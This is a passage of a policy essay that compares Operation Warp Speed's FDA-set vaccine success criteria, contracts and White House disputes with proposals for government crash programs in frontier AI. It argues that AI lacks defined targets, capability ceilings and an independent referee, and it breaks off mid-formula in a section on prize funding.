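# Clear success criteria in crash programs: Operation Warp Speed and the case of frontier AI

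## Operation Warp Speed and the idea of copying it for AI

Operation Warp Speed was the United States government's program to speed up the development, manufacture and delivery of Covid-19 vaccines. It ran from May 2020 to early 2021, cost about $18 billion by the usual estimate, and relied on private companies for the vaccines themselves. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, authorized the first two vaccines in December 2020, less than a year after work on them began. People have since called for a Warp Speed for other technologies, now including artificial intelligence.

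The FDA told companies in advance what results a vaccine would need before the agency would authorize it for public use. This feature of Operation Warp Speed gets less attention than its funding or speed, but the comparison with AI depends on it. No regulator has set such criteria for the most advanced AI systems, and it is not obvious that one could. A government that wanted to pay for faster progress in AI would first have to define the results it was paying for.

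### What the program was

The government announced Warp Speed on May 15, 2020, as a partnership between the Department of Health and Human Services and the Department of Defense. The goal was 300 million doses of a safe and effective vaccine, the first of them by January 2021. Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, led the science, and an army general, Gustave Perna, led operations. Many informed observers thought the goal was out of reach. *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations* (D'Souza, Hoyt and colleagues, 2024) explains that a new vaccine usually takes ten years or more, and that fewer than 7% of the candidates sponsored outside industry are ever licensed.

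The program backed six candidates, two for each of three technologies: messenger RNA (Moderna, and Pfizer with its German partner BioNTech), viral vectors (Janssen and AstraZeneca) and proteins with an immune-boosting additive (Novavax, and Sanofi with GlaxoSmithKline). No messenger RNA vaccine had been licensed before. Backing three technologies was insurance in case one did not work against this virus, since both candidates that used it would probably fail but the other four could still succeed. Officials picked the candidates and left the design to the companies, but the companies were building on a decade of publicly funded research into coronaviruses and RNA delivery.

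To save time, companies overlapped steps that they would normally take one after another. They ran some trial phases together and started large-scale manufacturing before they knew whether the vaccine worked, with the government carrying much of the financial risk. Every company still collected safety and antibody data from a small number of people before starting large trials, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress.

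In December 2020 the FDA gave the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines emergency use authorization, which permits the use of an unlicensed product during a declared emergency. Both had shown about 95% efficacy in their trials, and vaccination of the public began on December 14. But by the end of January 2021, GAO found, the companies had released 63.7 million doses, about 32% of the 200 million due by the end of March. The FDA eventually authorized four of the program's six candidates. D'Souza and colleagues cite an estimate that vaccines funded by the program prevented 235,000 deaths and 1.6 million hospitalizations in the United States in their first ten months. The effect of the program itself is harder to estimate, since some vaccine would probably have arrived later without it.

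The program's cost is less certain than its dates. GAO counted about $13 billion in commitments by the end of 2020. Most accounts give $18 billion, but two officials, Robert Kadlec and Paul Mango, have suggested $26 to $30 billion, and the news site Rappler, reporting on a later GAO review, gave more than $30 billion for developing, making and buying vaccines. The figures presumably differ in part because they were counted at different dates and include different purchases. The economic case holds at any of these figures, since one estimate that D'Souza and colleagues use puts the expected losses from the pandemic at $26 billion a day for the United States alone.

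Slaoui left in February 2021, and the operation soon returned to ordinary bureaucratic process. The partnership was renamed the Countermeasures Acceleration Group, and GAO reported that by the end of 2021 it had dissolved and passed its work to the health department.

### Some terms

Warp Speed was a crash program, a government effort that spends heavily and runs steps in parallel to get a technology much sooner than usual. Its planners modeled it on the Manhattan Project, which developed the first atomic bomb during the Second World War. That project built large plants for three ways of enriching uranium before it had finished testing any of them.

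A success criterion is a test, set in advance, of whether a program or product has done what its sponsor asked. For the Covid vaccines, the test was whether they prevented enough disease in a large trial, with acceptable safety. A referee is a body, independent of both the developer and the program, that decides whether the product has passed. The FDA filled that role for the vaccines, but it is part of the same health department that helped run Warp Speed, so its independence rested mostly on its procedures and staff.

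Governments can support innovation with push funding, which covers the cost of the work whether or not it succeeds, or pull funding, which pays only when someone delivers a specified result. Warp Speed used both. Five of the six vaccine candidates received push funding for research and for building factories early, while Pfizer turned it down. All six had advance contracts that promised a price per dose once the FDA authorized the vaccine. A government can offer push funding with only a loose idea of what the work will produce, but it has to define what triggers payment before it can write a pull contract.

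Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The definition doesn't fix a level of ability, so models drop out of the category as better ones appear. The term artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an attempt to name such a level. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) defines it as AI that matches or exceeds human capabilities in all cognitive areas. Other definitions require less or much more. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Developing an AI Action Plan* describes a weak form that could take over much of the work people do at a computer, and a strong form with robotic abilities that could assemble a car from scratch by following written instructions. A contract for AGI would therefore need to specify which form it covers. Superintelligence, the term now common in Washington, usually means AI well beyond the best human ability.

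### From vaccines to AI

Calls to reuse the Warp Speed model began with medicine and later extended to AI. The Institute for Progress' *How To Reuse the Operation Warp Speed Model* (2023) noted the demand for "A Warp Speed, but for Alzheimer's" and warned that the original had depended on a particular environment. In 2024 a congressional commission proposed a Manhattan Project-style effort to fund AI as smart as people or smarter. Tong's *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* reported that the commission stressed public-private partnerships but gave no specific investment strategy. The Special Competitive Studies Project's memo to the President, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), borrowed from Warp Speed by name, as did *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), a Washington Examiner column by the economist and AI entrepreneur Sebastien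 Laye.

The federal government has not adopted any of these plans, but it has started to organize. On October 4, 2026, President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal efforts so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to the text reprinted in RedState's *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord* (2026). Wasinger and Yang (2026) write in *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* that the Force has 120 days to recommend what the government's role should be. Leading the world is a goal relative to rivals, and the announcement gives no test an auditor could use to tell whether the effort had succeeded and no point at which it would end.

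D'Souza and colleagues offer criteria for judging such ideas, although their case studies are medical and climate technologies, not AI. They hold that a problem suits a crash program when it matters to the whole nation, delay would be very harmful, solving it takes unusual coordination, the technological goal is well defined, and the commercial market will not deliver by itself. Frontier AI has trouble meeting at least two of these criteria. Its goal is undefined, and the gap in the market is far from obvious because private companies already do most of the development without a public contract.

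### The argument

In numbered steps, the argument about criteria runs as follows.

1. In 2020 the US government got vaccines quickly by contract, and it left their design to private companies.
2. It could do this because a regulator had defined success. The companies knew what they had to show, and the government could promise to pay once they had shown it.
3. Frontier AI has no such definition. It lacks an agreed target, a capability ceiling (a level of ability beyond which the program will not build, or not yet) and a safety standard with a body entitled to refuse approval.
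4. A contract to speed up frontier AI must therefore either leave the result open, so that the company decides what public money buys, or contain a result that the government has chosen.
5. So the government cannot buy frontier AI the way it bought vaccines. It would have to give up its say over the outcome or take on the decision about what to build.

The first step is close to plain history. The second makes a causal claim, and its strength depends on how one reads "because". D'Souza and colleagues support a modest reading, arguing that pull funding may be infeasible without a detailed target product profile, a written list of the properties a product must have. They do not support the bolder reading, that the criteria explain why Warp Speed worked. They call its enormous budget perhaps the single key feature, since most of the others depend on it, and they give a good part of the credit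 to earlier science. We cannot tell from one successful program how much each ingredient contributed.

Step three is a claim about the present and could go out of date. In June 2026 a federal framework for frontier AI still existed only as drafts and proposals. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Fatima Faisal Khan, 2026) examined one of these, from the AI company OpenAI, provision by provision. That autumn the leading developers agreed at the White House to embed outside evaluators in their laboratories. These evaluators might become a referee if someone gave them a standard to apply and the authority to say no.

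The fourth step is the most open to dispute. The FDA is part of the state, so the state chose the result for vaccines too, but it left the means open and let three quite different technologies compete for the same approval. Arguably, it could do the same for AI. The best reply is that the disease had already settled what a Covid vaccine was for, whereas a general-purpose AI system has no such given purpose, so whoever picks the tests it must pass largely picks its purposes as well. That reply is plausible, but it is an inference. The argument as a whole is also an inference, because D'Souza and colleagues supply the general condition about defined goals but do not apply it to frontier AI.

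### The rival answers

There are four main ways to resist the conclusion or to sidestep it.

- The criteria can be written, if not for AGI in general then for some narrower or intermediate goal.
- The criteria are unnecessary, because the government can supply inputs such as computing power, electricity and cheap loans and let companies decide what to make with them.
- The government should run the project itself and choose the result openly.
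- The government should not race for AGI at all.

The first has published advocates. Laye wants the government to set definitions, benchmarks and tests for an AI system that would compress ten years of progress in AI research into one, though he does not supply the tests. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, propose thresholds for the point at which automated AI research becomes severely risky. These thresholds are meant to trigger a redirection of research, so we can only infer that similar ones could govern a purchase. The Townhall opinion column *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) proposes a narrower goal. It would aim the Genesis Mission, a federal AI program, at curing cancer before the end of the President's term. Cancer drugs at least have an existing regulator to judge them. However, D'Souza and colleagues doubt that cancer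 research is mature enough for a program with a deadline.

Published sources propose the policy in the second answer but mostly don't give the reasoning behind it. The Special Competitive Studies Project recommends a national infrastructure bank that would offer low-interest loans, loan guarantees and equity investments for large AGI projects. An essay in the Hamiltonian Journal compares the race for AGI to the problem President Roosevelt faced in 1940, when he mobilized private manufacturers for war production without nationalizing them. Neither is a reply to the argument about criteria, so the claim that providing inputs would make a definition of success unnecessary is an inference from them. The wartime example is also awkward support for that claim, because the army already knew what it needed tanks to do.

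The Special Competitive Studies Project also published the proposal for a state-run effort, a memo calling for an AGI computing cluster on a military installation under a general officer. The memo likens this arrangement to Warp Speed's, but it copies only the chain of command and not the success criteria. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* examines government control of AGI development as a scenario and discusses how to make it less dangerous, but does not recommend it. The idea that state control would supply the missing definition of success is again an inference, and a weak one, because officials in charge of a laboratory would still need to know when it had succeeded.

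Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argue for the fourth answer in a paper summarized by Nolan (2025) in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan Project'*. They oppose a government-backed push for AGI because they think rival states would sabotage the project or escalate. Their objection doesn't depend on how contracts are worded, so it would stand even if someone wrote a perfect success criterion.

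## How the vaccine criteria were set and what they required

The claim that a regulator had defined success in advance rests on two documents the FDA published in 2020. The first came out on June 30, about six weeks after the government announced Warp Speed, and covered full approval, which the agency calls licensure. The second, on emergency use authorization, came out on October 6, four weeks before the presidential election. Both contain specific numbers, and the White House objected to one of those numbers.

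### The June guidance

The law lets the FDA license a vaccine that is safe, pure and potent and is made in facilities that can keep it that way, but it doesn't specify how much disease the vaccine has to prevent. The FDA supplied that detail in *Development and Licensure of Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020). The document made recommendations, and a company could propose another approach that satisfied the law.

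The FDA wanted direct evidence that a vaccine protected people. A company couldn't get approval by showing that its product raised antibodies, because nobody yet knew which immune response predicted protection. It had to run a large trial, assign volunteers at random to vaccine or placebo without letting them or the investigators know who got which, and count the Covid-19 cases in each group.

A trial's endpoint is the outcome used to judge whether a product works. According to the FDA's *Development, authorization and licensure of vaccines to prevent COVID-19* (2020), a briefing paper that reprints the June text, the agency accepted either laboratory-confirmed Covid-19 or confirmed infection, with or without symptoms, as the endpoint. The FDA also recommended that every trial include one common measure so that officials could compare vaccines later. This measure was a confirmed infection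 with at least one of eleven listed symptoms, such as fever, cough or a new loss of taste.

Efficacy is the percentage by which a vaccine lowers the rate of disease compared with placebo. The FDA required the trial's best estimate of efficacy to be at least 50% and the lower end of the confidence interval, the range of values plausible given the data, to be above 30%. Companies could analyze the data before the trial ended, but early results had to meet the same standard, and companies had to adjust the interval because analyzing the data more than once gives a vaccine extra chances to succeed by luck.

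The FDA set the same safety requirements as for any preventive vaccine, which usually means that at least 3,000 people must have received the intended doses. Companies had to record ordinary reactions for at least a week after each dose, other adverse events for three to four weeks, and serious ones for at least six months after the last dose. The agency was particularly concerned about what it called enhanced respiratory disease. In some animal studies of vaccines against related coronaviruses, vaccinated animals had developed lung damage when later exposed to the virus. Companies therefore had to monitor their trials for an excess of severe cases among vaccinated people and decide in advance when a trial would be halted.

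A trial only tests the batches that its volunteers receive, so the FDA also wanted proof that later batches would match them. Companies had to validate their production process, typically with data from at least three commercial-scale batches. They also had to test the product for purity, identity and potency, show that it stayed stable in its final container, and have a quality control unit with the authority to review and release each product. Inspections remained part of the review, although the agency said it might rely on records where the pandemic kept inspectors away. Pfizer faced the problem of matching batches because it changed its process to make more doses. It planned to give each batch from the new process to about 250 trial participants and report their results alongside those of people who had received the old version.

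### Working the numbers

Pfizer's *Protocol C4591001 (PF-07302048) Statistical Analysis Plan* (2020) gives the formula for efficacy:

Efficacy = 100 × (1 − IRR)

IRR is the incidence rate ratio, the rate of illness in the vaccine group divided by the rate in the placebo group. If the two groups are the same size and researchers follow them for the same time, the IRR is close to the number of vaccine cases (v) divided by the number of placebo cases (p). Pfizer's trial had 8 vaccine cases and 162 placebo cases, a ratio of 0.049, which gives an efficacy of 95.1%.

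The groups differed slightly in size. *Review of Covid-19 vaccine clinical trials* gives 17,411 people in the vaccine group and 17,511 in the placebo group. Efficacy calculated from those figures is 95.0%, which matches the published result.

The lower bound takes one more step. A standard approximation for a 95% interval is:

Lower bound = 100 × (1 − (v/p) × e^(1.96 × √(1/v + 1/p)))

The square root measures how far chance alone could have shifted the ratio, and it shrinks as cases accumulate. For Pfizer's 8 and 162 cases, the formula gives a lower bound of 90.0% and an upper bound of 97.6%. *nSARS-CoV-2 and COVID-19 Pandemic* reports the published interval as 90.3% to 97.6%, so the approximation is close enough to show how the FDA's rule behaves. The table applies the formula to Pfizer's result and to four invented ones.

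| Vaccine cases | Placebo cases | Estimated efficacy | Lower bound | Meets both conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 162 | 95% | 90% | Yes |
| 51 | 102 | 50% | 30.02% | Yes, barely |
| 10 | 20 | 50% | −7% | No |
| 6 | 24 | 75% | 39% | Yes |
| 110 | 200 | 45% | 31% | No |

A trial that finds exactly 50% efficacy needs approximately 153 cases before the lower bound clears 30%, and somewhat more under a stricter method or with an allowance for early looks at the data. With only 30 cases, the same estimate falls far short, because the data can't rule out that the vaccine does nothing. But a much better vaccine can pass with 30 cases, so the rule let strong vaccines finish earlier than marginal ones.

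The last row shows why the FDA needed both conditions. A trial with enough cases can establish beyond reasonable doubt that a vaccine is more than 30% effective, even if the vaccine is too weak to pass.

Pfizer planned its trial around 164 cases, which would give it a 90% chance of showing that the vaccine's efficacy exceeded 30% if the true figure was 60%. To collect the cases within six months, the company calculated that it needed about 22,000 people in each group, assuming that 1.3% of the placebo group would fall ill each year and that a fifth of participants would drop out of the analysis. The plan described the trial as event-driven, meaning that the number of cases determined when the main analysis could happen, so the result would come sooner if the epidemic spread quickly.

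### What the October guidance added

The law requires less evidence for emergency use than for licensure. To authorize emergency use, the FDA must find it reasonable to believe that a product may be effective and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks. The agency decided that this standard was too loose for a vaccine that millions of healthy people would take. The FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020) called for clear and compelling evidence of safety and efficacy from at least one well-designed phase 3 trial, the large final stage of testing.

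The agency kept the 50% and 30% conditions and added others. Companies had to follow participants for a median of at least two months after their last dose. They needed at least a month of data on serious adverse events for well over 3,000 vaccinated people. They also needed enough severe Covid cases, generally five or more in the placebo group, to judge whether the vaccine was making the disease worse. Before authorizing any vaccine, the FDA expected to have its outside advisers review the data in a public meeting.

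Krause and Gruber (2020), who both worked in the FDA's vaccine office, explained in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines* why the agency chose two months of follow-up. Harmful reactions that vaccines plausibly cause generally begin within six weeks, so two months would let most of them appear and give doctors some time to examine them. The first wave of antibodies peaks within about a month, and if protection depended on those antibodies, a decline in protection might start to show in the second month.

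They also admitted that two months was short. The FDA generally wants six months of safety data before it licenses a vaccine, and a draft from the World Health Organization asked for three months of efficacy data even for emergency use. Some of the Covid vaccines also used technology that no licensed vaccine had used before. Peter Marks, who directed the FDA center responsible for vaccines, says in Mezher's *Marks sheds more light on COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance* (2020) that the agency chose two months because most participants would by then have passed the period of greatest concern. He says it was trying to balance the lives an earlier vaccine would save against knowing more about side effects.

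### Why the test was possible

The FDA took much of this from existing practice. Vaccine makers already knew the 3,000-person norm, the six months of follow-up and the three production batches. The six-week window for side effects came from experience with earlier vaccines. As the FDA noted in its briefing paper, the same legal requirements applied to every vaccine, whatever its technology. The regulator could therefore judge the result without having a view on which design was better.

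Random assignment let researchers estimate how many vaccinated people would have fallen ill anyway, which would otherwise have been very hard. Infection rates in 2020 varied with lockdowns, local outbreaks and people's own caution. In a large randomized trial these affect both groups about equally, so the placebo group shows roughly what would have happened without the vaccine. Blinding protects the comparison from changes in behavior and biased judgment. Pfizer's vaccine and placebo could look different, so the staff who prepared and gave the injections knew which was which, but the participants, investigators and other site staff did not.

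Pfizer also had little power over the outcome. Once the trial had begun, no change in marketing or presentation could affect whether a volunteer developed symptoms and tested positive. Pfizer did make choices that affected the final percentage, such as counting cases in its main analysis only from seven days after the second dose, and only in people with no sign of earlier infection. But it had to write those choices into a plan and couldn't pick the most flattering definition after seeing the results.

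Not every technology meets these conditions. The test also depended on a disease common enough to produce cases within months, and on an outcome that nearly everyone agreed was bad.

### Why 50% was still a judgment

The agency did not use a formula to set the 50% figure. On July 8, a week after the June guidance appeared, Marks was asked how the agency had arrived at it. Mezher's *Marks on COVID-19 vaccine efficacy, EUAs and challenge trials* (2020) quotes his answer: "Can we show you some calculation of how we got there? No". He said the number reflected what the agency could tolerate, and that its vaccine guidance didn't typically include a specific efficacy target.

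Marks argued against a much lower threshold because an efficacy estimate well below 50% would have a lower bound at which the vaccine might do very little. He also warned that if the FDA insisted on 70% or 80%, there might be no vaccine until enough people had caught the virus to produce herd immunity without one. Yet he thought that eradicating the virus would probably take a vaccine of around 70% efficacy, taken by at least 70% of the population. The threshold was the minimum the agency would accept, and it was lower than what he thought the country needed to end the pandemic.

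Heidt, in *FDA to Require 50 Percent Efficacy for COVID-19 Vaccines*, reported that some outside experts thought the 50% threshold was too low and others thought it was too demanding. Both views have some merit. A vaccine that prevented 40% of cases could still have saved many lives in the autumn of 2020, but it would have failed the FDA's rule. On the other hand, a weak first vaccine makes better ones harder to test, an effect its own trial doesn't measure. Krause and Gruber point out that testing a better vaccine depends on keeping people in placebo groups, and volunteers have less reason to stay in one when they can get a vaccine elsewhere.

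The trial results didn't settle the argument over the threshold, because the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines were about 95% effective and would have passed at either 50% or 80%. If the best candidate had been 48% effective, the FDA would have had to choose between keeping its published 50% threshold and giving in to heavy public pressure, and we don't know what it would have done.

### The dispute with the White House

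The two-month requirement led to a conflict. The fullest account is an August 2022 report by the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis. The subcommittee had a Democratic majority (PBS NewsHour, *House panel says Trump staffers pressured FDA to authorize unproven COVID-19 treatment*, 2022), and much of its account of the vaccine guidance depends on an interview with Stephen Hahn, the FDA commissioner at the time, who had his own conduct to defend. But the subcommittee also obtained internal emails and text messages, and the central events match press coverage from 2020.

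The FDA sent its draft guidance to the health department and the White House in September 2020. By then it was clear that two months of follow-up would push any authorization past the November 3 election. Hahn said that officials in the health secretary's office questioned the amount of data, and that Mark Meadows, the White House chief of staff, and others objected to the 60 days of follow-up. On September 23 President Trump called the guidance "a political move" and said that the White House might or might not approve it. Six days later, with the draft still unapproved, Marks warned Hahn in an email that the uncertainty was causing more problems than a decision either way would.

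The FDA got around the delay on October 6 by releasing briefing papers for a meeting of its advisers, with an appendix that summarized what it had already been telling individual companies, including the two months. Hahn informed the White House but didn't ask for permission. Meadows called later that day to say the formal guidance was approved. Regulatory Focus' *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* (2020) confirms that the formal document followed within hours, and GBH's *FDA releases long-awaited COVID-19 vaccine guidance* (2020) attributed the wait to White House review. The formal version kept the two months, and Trump called it "another political hit job".

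In September 2020 the heads of nine vaccine makers, including Pfizer and Moderna, publicly pledged to seek authorization only after a large trial designed to satisfy expert regulators such as the FDA. Wechsler (2020), in *Industry Backs Clear FDA Standards for COVID Vaccine Authorization*, reported that industry leaders also supported the October guidance. They had a commercial reason to do so. Marks had said in July that a third or half of Americans were hesitant about taking a Covid vaccine, and a suspicion that politicians had lowered the standard would probably have increased that hesitancy. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, told a symposium on October 6 that he couldn't imagine a company undermining the agency's role, because drugmakers needed public affirmation of that role more than anything else. If he was right, weaker guidance might not have brought a vaccine before the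 election, since the companies had reason to follow the stricter version anyway.

The FDA had been less firm in August over convalescent plasma, a treatment made from the blood of recovered patients. Scientists at the National Institutes of Health thought the evidence of benefit was too weak. Trump complained about the delay, and the FDA authorized plasma on August 23, the day before the Republican convention began. Hahn misstated the data at the press conference and later apologized. Two cases are too few to show what made the difference, but a specific number was probably easier to defend than the general standard of "may be effective". Newspapers had already reported the two-month figure in September, and Hahn told the subcommittee that he resisted changes because they would become public and damage confidence in vaccines.

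In December the White House pressured the FDA again, this time over speed. The FDA's advisers met about Pfizer's vaccine on December 10, and that evening Hahn told Meadows that the agency had decided to authorize it. The next day Trump demanded on Twitter that Hahn release the vaccines immediately. Meadows called Hahn, who said that Meadows made an unfinished remark that might have been about Hahn's job. Press reports said that Meadows had told Hahn to resign if the FDA didn't authorize the vaccine by the end of the day. The FDA authorized it that day. If Meadows did make a threat, it could have changed the timing by a few days at most, because the agency had already made its decision based on the data. Still, an official whom the White House can dismiss has limited independence, and Hahn later said that making the FDA independent of the health department should be strongly considered.

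### What the endpoint left out

The main result measured how well a vaccine prevented illness over a few months, but not whether vaccinated people still passed the virus on. The June guidance recommended that companies measure infection, with or without symptoms, at least as a secondary or exploratory outcome, but its efficacy criteria did not include transmission. Pfizer's main analysis counted people with confirmed Covid-19, so it would have missed an infected participant who had no symptoms, even if that person infected their whole household.

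The trial supplied much less evidence on severe illness, the outcome that filled hospitals. A review of vaccine progress, *COVID‐19*, gives one severe case in Pfizer's vaccine group and nine in its placebo group. The split is encouraging, but ten cases are too few to put the lower bound on efficacy above 30%, so the result for severe disease alone would not have passed the FDA's main test. The agency had anticipated this and suggested that companies consider making their trials large enough to test severe disease separately, though it did not require them to.

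Two months of follow-up was also too short to show how long protection lasted. The trials of Shingrix, a shingles vaccine, followed participants for a median of more than three years. The FDA wanted the Covid trials to keep their placebo groups after authorization to continue the comparison. This proved difficult because people on placebo could now ask for an effective vaccine. *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccines* noted at the end of 2020 that vaccinating placebo recipients would make long-term blinded study of the vaccines' protection impossible. Trials of this size could also miss rare side effects.

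The agency accepted indirect evidence for some groups. Pfizer planned to enroll up to about 2,000 adolescents aged 12 to 15, too few to judge efficacy from their cases alone at the rates it expected. It would compare their antibody levels with those of main-trial participants aged 16 to 25. Antibody levels couldn't establish efficacy at the start, but the agency accepted them for extending a vaccine to a neighboring age group.

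The trials also measured protection against the virus as it circulated in 2020. They could not test protection against later variants such as Omicron, which spread from late 2021, so a vaccine that had passed could become less effective as the virus changed. The criteria had to change too, and the FDA replaced its October guidance in February 2021, then replaced that version in May with *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2021).

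## How the criteria governed money and decisions in Operation Warp Speed

Every company in Warp Speed needed the FDA to authorize its vaccine, so officials could organize the program around that one event. They could pay companies when the FDA authorized a vaccine, choose candidates that seemed likely to be authorized in time, end contracts when a candidate fell short, and cite the FDA's decision when they asked people to get vaccinated. However, authorization controlled less of the money than one might expect.

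### Paying for doses

According to GAO's April 2021 review, *COVID‐19*, the government made awards worth an estimated $12.8 billion to the six companies between March and November 2020 to develop, make or sell an initial 600 million doses. The main production agreements, for 100 million doses each, add up to about $8.75 billion. Much of the rest presumably paid for development. For example, the health department awarded Moderna $430 million in April 2020 for clinical trials and related work.

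The table gives the terms of the production agreements. For the last four companies, the figure per dose is the value of the agreement divided by 100 million.

| Company | Value | Per dose | When the government paid | Grounds for ending the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | $1.95 billion | $19.50 | After authorization or licensure, as doses arrived | Pfizer stops development for listed reasons, or the FDA revokes authorization and seems unlikely to restore it |
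| Moderna | $1.2 billion | $12.25, plus $3 if authorized by January 31, 2021 | At milestones, before any authorization | Moderna fails to get authorization, or the government chooses to end it |
| Janssen | $1 billion | $10 | At milestones, before any authorization | Janssen stops development, the FDA revokes authorization, or Janssen leaves serious manufacturing failures uncorrected |
| AstraZeneca | $1.2 billion | $12 | At milestones, before any authorization | The FDA halts trials for a set period or revokes authorization, AstraZeneca stops development, or ending it serves the government's interest |
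| Novavax | $1.6 billion | $16 | At milestones, before any authorization | Ending it serves the government's interest |
| Sanofi and GlaxoSmithKline | $1.8 billion | $18 | At milestones, before any authorization | Ending it serves the government's interest |

Pfizer's agreement came closest to paying only for results. The government owed nothing until the FDA had authorized or licensed the vaccine and Pfizer had delivered doses. According to *Explaining Operation Warp Speed*, a fact sheet from the Department of Health and Human Services, Pfizer would deliver doses if its vaccine received authorization or licensure "as outlined in FDA guidance", after a large phase 3 trial. That wording suggests that the agreement relied on the FDA's standard and did not set a separate efficacy figure. If so, when the FDA asked in October for two months of follow-up, Pfizer had to meet the new requirement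 to get paid, without any need to renegotiate the agreement.

GAO found that the other five companies had looser terms and could collect milestone payments, fixed sums for completing agreed intermediate steps, before the FDA authorized their vaccines. D'Souza and colleagues instead describe all six companies' contracts as promising a price per dose upon authorization. For the five, authorization mainly determined whether the public could receive the doses. HHS explained that Sanofi's doses could go to clinical trials or, if the FDA authorized the vaccine, to the vaccination campaign. The government would own them in either case.

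The FDA's decision directly triggered Pfizer's $1.95 billion, about 15% of the initial awards, and a Moderna bonus worth up to $300 million. The prospect of further orders was probably a stronger incentive. Moderna's contract gave the government four options, each for another 100 million doses at $16.50 a dose. By February 2021 the government had used two, worth $3.3 billion, and had bought another 200 million doses from Pfizer. It announced the first of the Moderna orders on December 11, 2020, a week before the FDA authorized that vaccine, so officials were presumably acting on the trial results without waiting for the formal decision.

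### What development money bought

By refusing development money, Pfizer also limited what the government could see and do. The other five companies agreed to let officials into their factories, where they could watch production and learn about problems early. Pfizer's agreement did not include this access, and Pfizer did all its own manufacturing.

The Department of Defense also negotiated a fallback with those five companies. If a company went bankrupt, or could not supply enough doses and decided to stop making the vaccine, it would have to license its formula and know-how so that another manufacturer could produce the vaccine for the government. The clause did not apply if a company had quality problems but wanted to continue, if it raised its price steeply on a later contract, or if the government just wanted a second manufacturer to make more doses. Officials could not get even this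 protection from Pfizer, because the government had played no part in developing its vaccine.

The Pfizer agreement therefore gave the company the most discretion and depended most on the FDA's test. The government stood to lose almost no money if the vaccine failed, but it had little control over how quickly Pfizer could make doses if the vaccine worked.

Much of the money went through other transaction agreements, flexible contracts that are exempt from most ordinary procurement rules. GAO put their share at $8.8 billion of the roughly $13 billion committed by the end of 2020. But Moderna's production deal was an ordinary federal contract, and Moderna finished only a week behind Pfizer, which had a flexible one. The flexible contracts may have helped, but they weren't essential.

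### Choosing the candidates

In August 2020, Moncef Slaoui and his colleague Matthew Hepburn published three criteria for choosing candidates, which GAO reproduces. A candidate needed strong animal data or early human data suggesting that it could be safe and effective. It had to be able, with the program's help, to enter a large phase 3 trial between July and November 2020 and produce efficacy results by mid-2021. Finally, its technology had to allow fast manufacturing, and the company had to be able to make more than 100 million doses by mid-2021.

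The first two criteria were about whether a candidate could pass the FDA's test soon enough. The third was about supply, which that test didn't measure. Officials originally considered a fourth technology, a weakened live virus that reproduces in the body, but they never announced a candidate that used it.

It is harder to show that the FDA's published standard guided the choice of vaccines. The health department had already funded Janssen, Moderna and Sanofi in March and April 2020, before Warp Speed existed and about three months before the June guidance. An early list of five finalists included Merck, which didn't make the final six, and left out Novavax and Sanofi, which did. The trade publication Pharmaceutical Technology noted at the time that nobody had explained how officials picked the five. Officials surely knew that any vaccine would need to succeed in a large trial, because that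 was normal practice, but they funded some vaccines before they knew about the 50% threshold.

### Deciding when to stop

Four of the six agreements listed an FDA decision, or the lack of one, as grounds for ending the deal. If Pfizer abandoned its vaccine over safety or efficacy, both sides expected to settle at no cost within 30 days. Moderna's contract shortened the usual 90-day limit on a stop-work order to 30 days, and Moderna could not claim extra payment for work it did after being told to stop. Janssen would get full payment for finished but undelivered vaccine and part payment for vaccine in production. AstraZeneca could recover a share of the price based on the work completed, plus reasonable costs. The parties would negotiate a fair reimbursement for Novavax and Sanofi.

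These terms limited the government's losses, but officials seem to have used them little in the program's first year. By late March 2021 the FDA had authorized only the Pfizer, Moderna and Janssen vaccines. AstraZeneca had announced phase 3 results but hadn't applied for US authorization. Novavax had final results from its British trial but none from its American one. Sanofi had begun a phase 2 study only in February and expected to start phase 3 in the second quarter, well outside the July-to-November window in the program's selection criteria. On April 1 GAO still counted 500 million doses from these three companies among the 1.2 billion under contract, with no firm delivery dates.

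The FDA authorized the Novavax vaccine in July 2022, long after the emergency phase of the program had ended, and never authorized AstraZeneca's or Sanofi's. Officials had responded to the early results by ordering more from Pfizer and Moderna and keeping the others in reserve. This was arguably sensible, because a late candidate might still have been useful if a problem had emerged with the mRNA vaccines, and the cost of waiting was small compared with the cost of the pandemic. But it means managers used the criteria mostly to decide where to spend more, and there is little sign that they used them to decide where to stop.

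The FDA could also halt a vaccine after authorizing it. On April 13, 2021, the agency and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended pausing use of Janssen's vaccine after six reports of a rare and severe type of blood clot. By then the vaccine had passed the test and the government had bought 100 million doses.

### Giving the public a reason to trust the vaccines

The published criteria let outsiders check the FDA's decisions against a standard the agency had set before it saw the results. D'Souza and colleagues say the guidance demonstrated objectivity and transparency. They also note that the FDA once turned a letter into guidance in two weeks, a process that typically takes a year.

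It is hard to tell how much this affected vaccination. About 91.7 million Americans had received at least one dose by late March 2021, but vaccine was still scarce, so the number reflects supply at least as much as confidence. A better test would compare people who knew about the FDA's standard with similar people who did not, but neither D'Souza and colleagues nor GAO makes that comparison.

### Paying for attempts and paying for success

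A government that can define success still has to decide how much of its funding should depend on achieving it. D'Souza and colleagues explain the trade-off with an example. Two companies each need to spend $1 billion to take a vaccine through trials and build the capacity to make it. One has a 50% chance of success and the other 10%. For simplicity, they assume that making the doses costs nothing more and that a company will take part if it expects to recover its $1 billion.

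If the government pays only for success, the smallest prize that will attract a company is:

Prize = up-front cost ÷ probability of success

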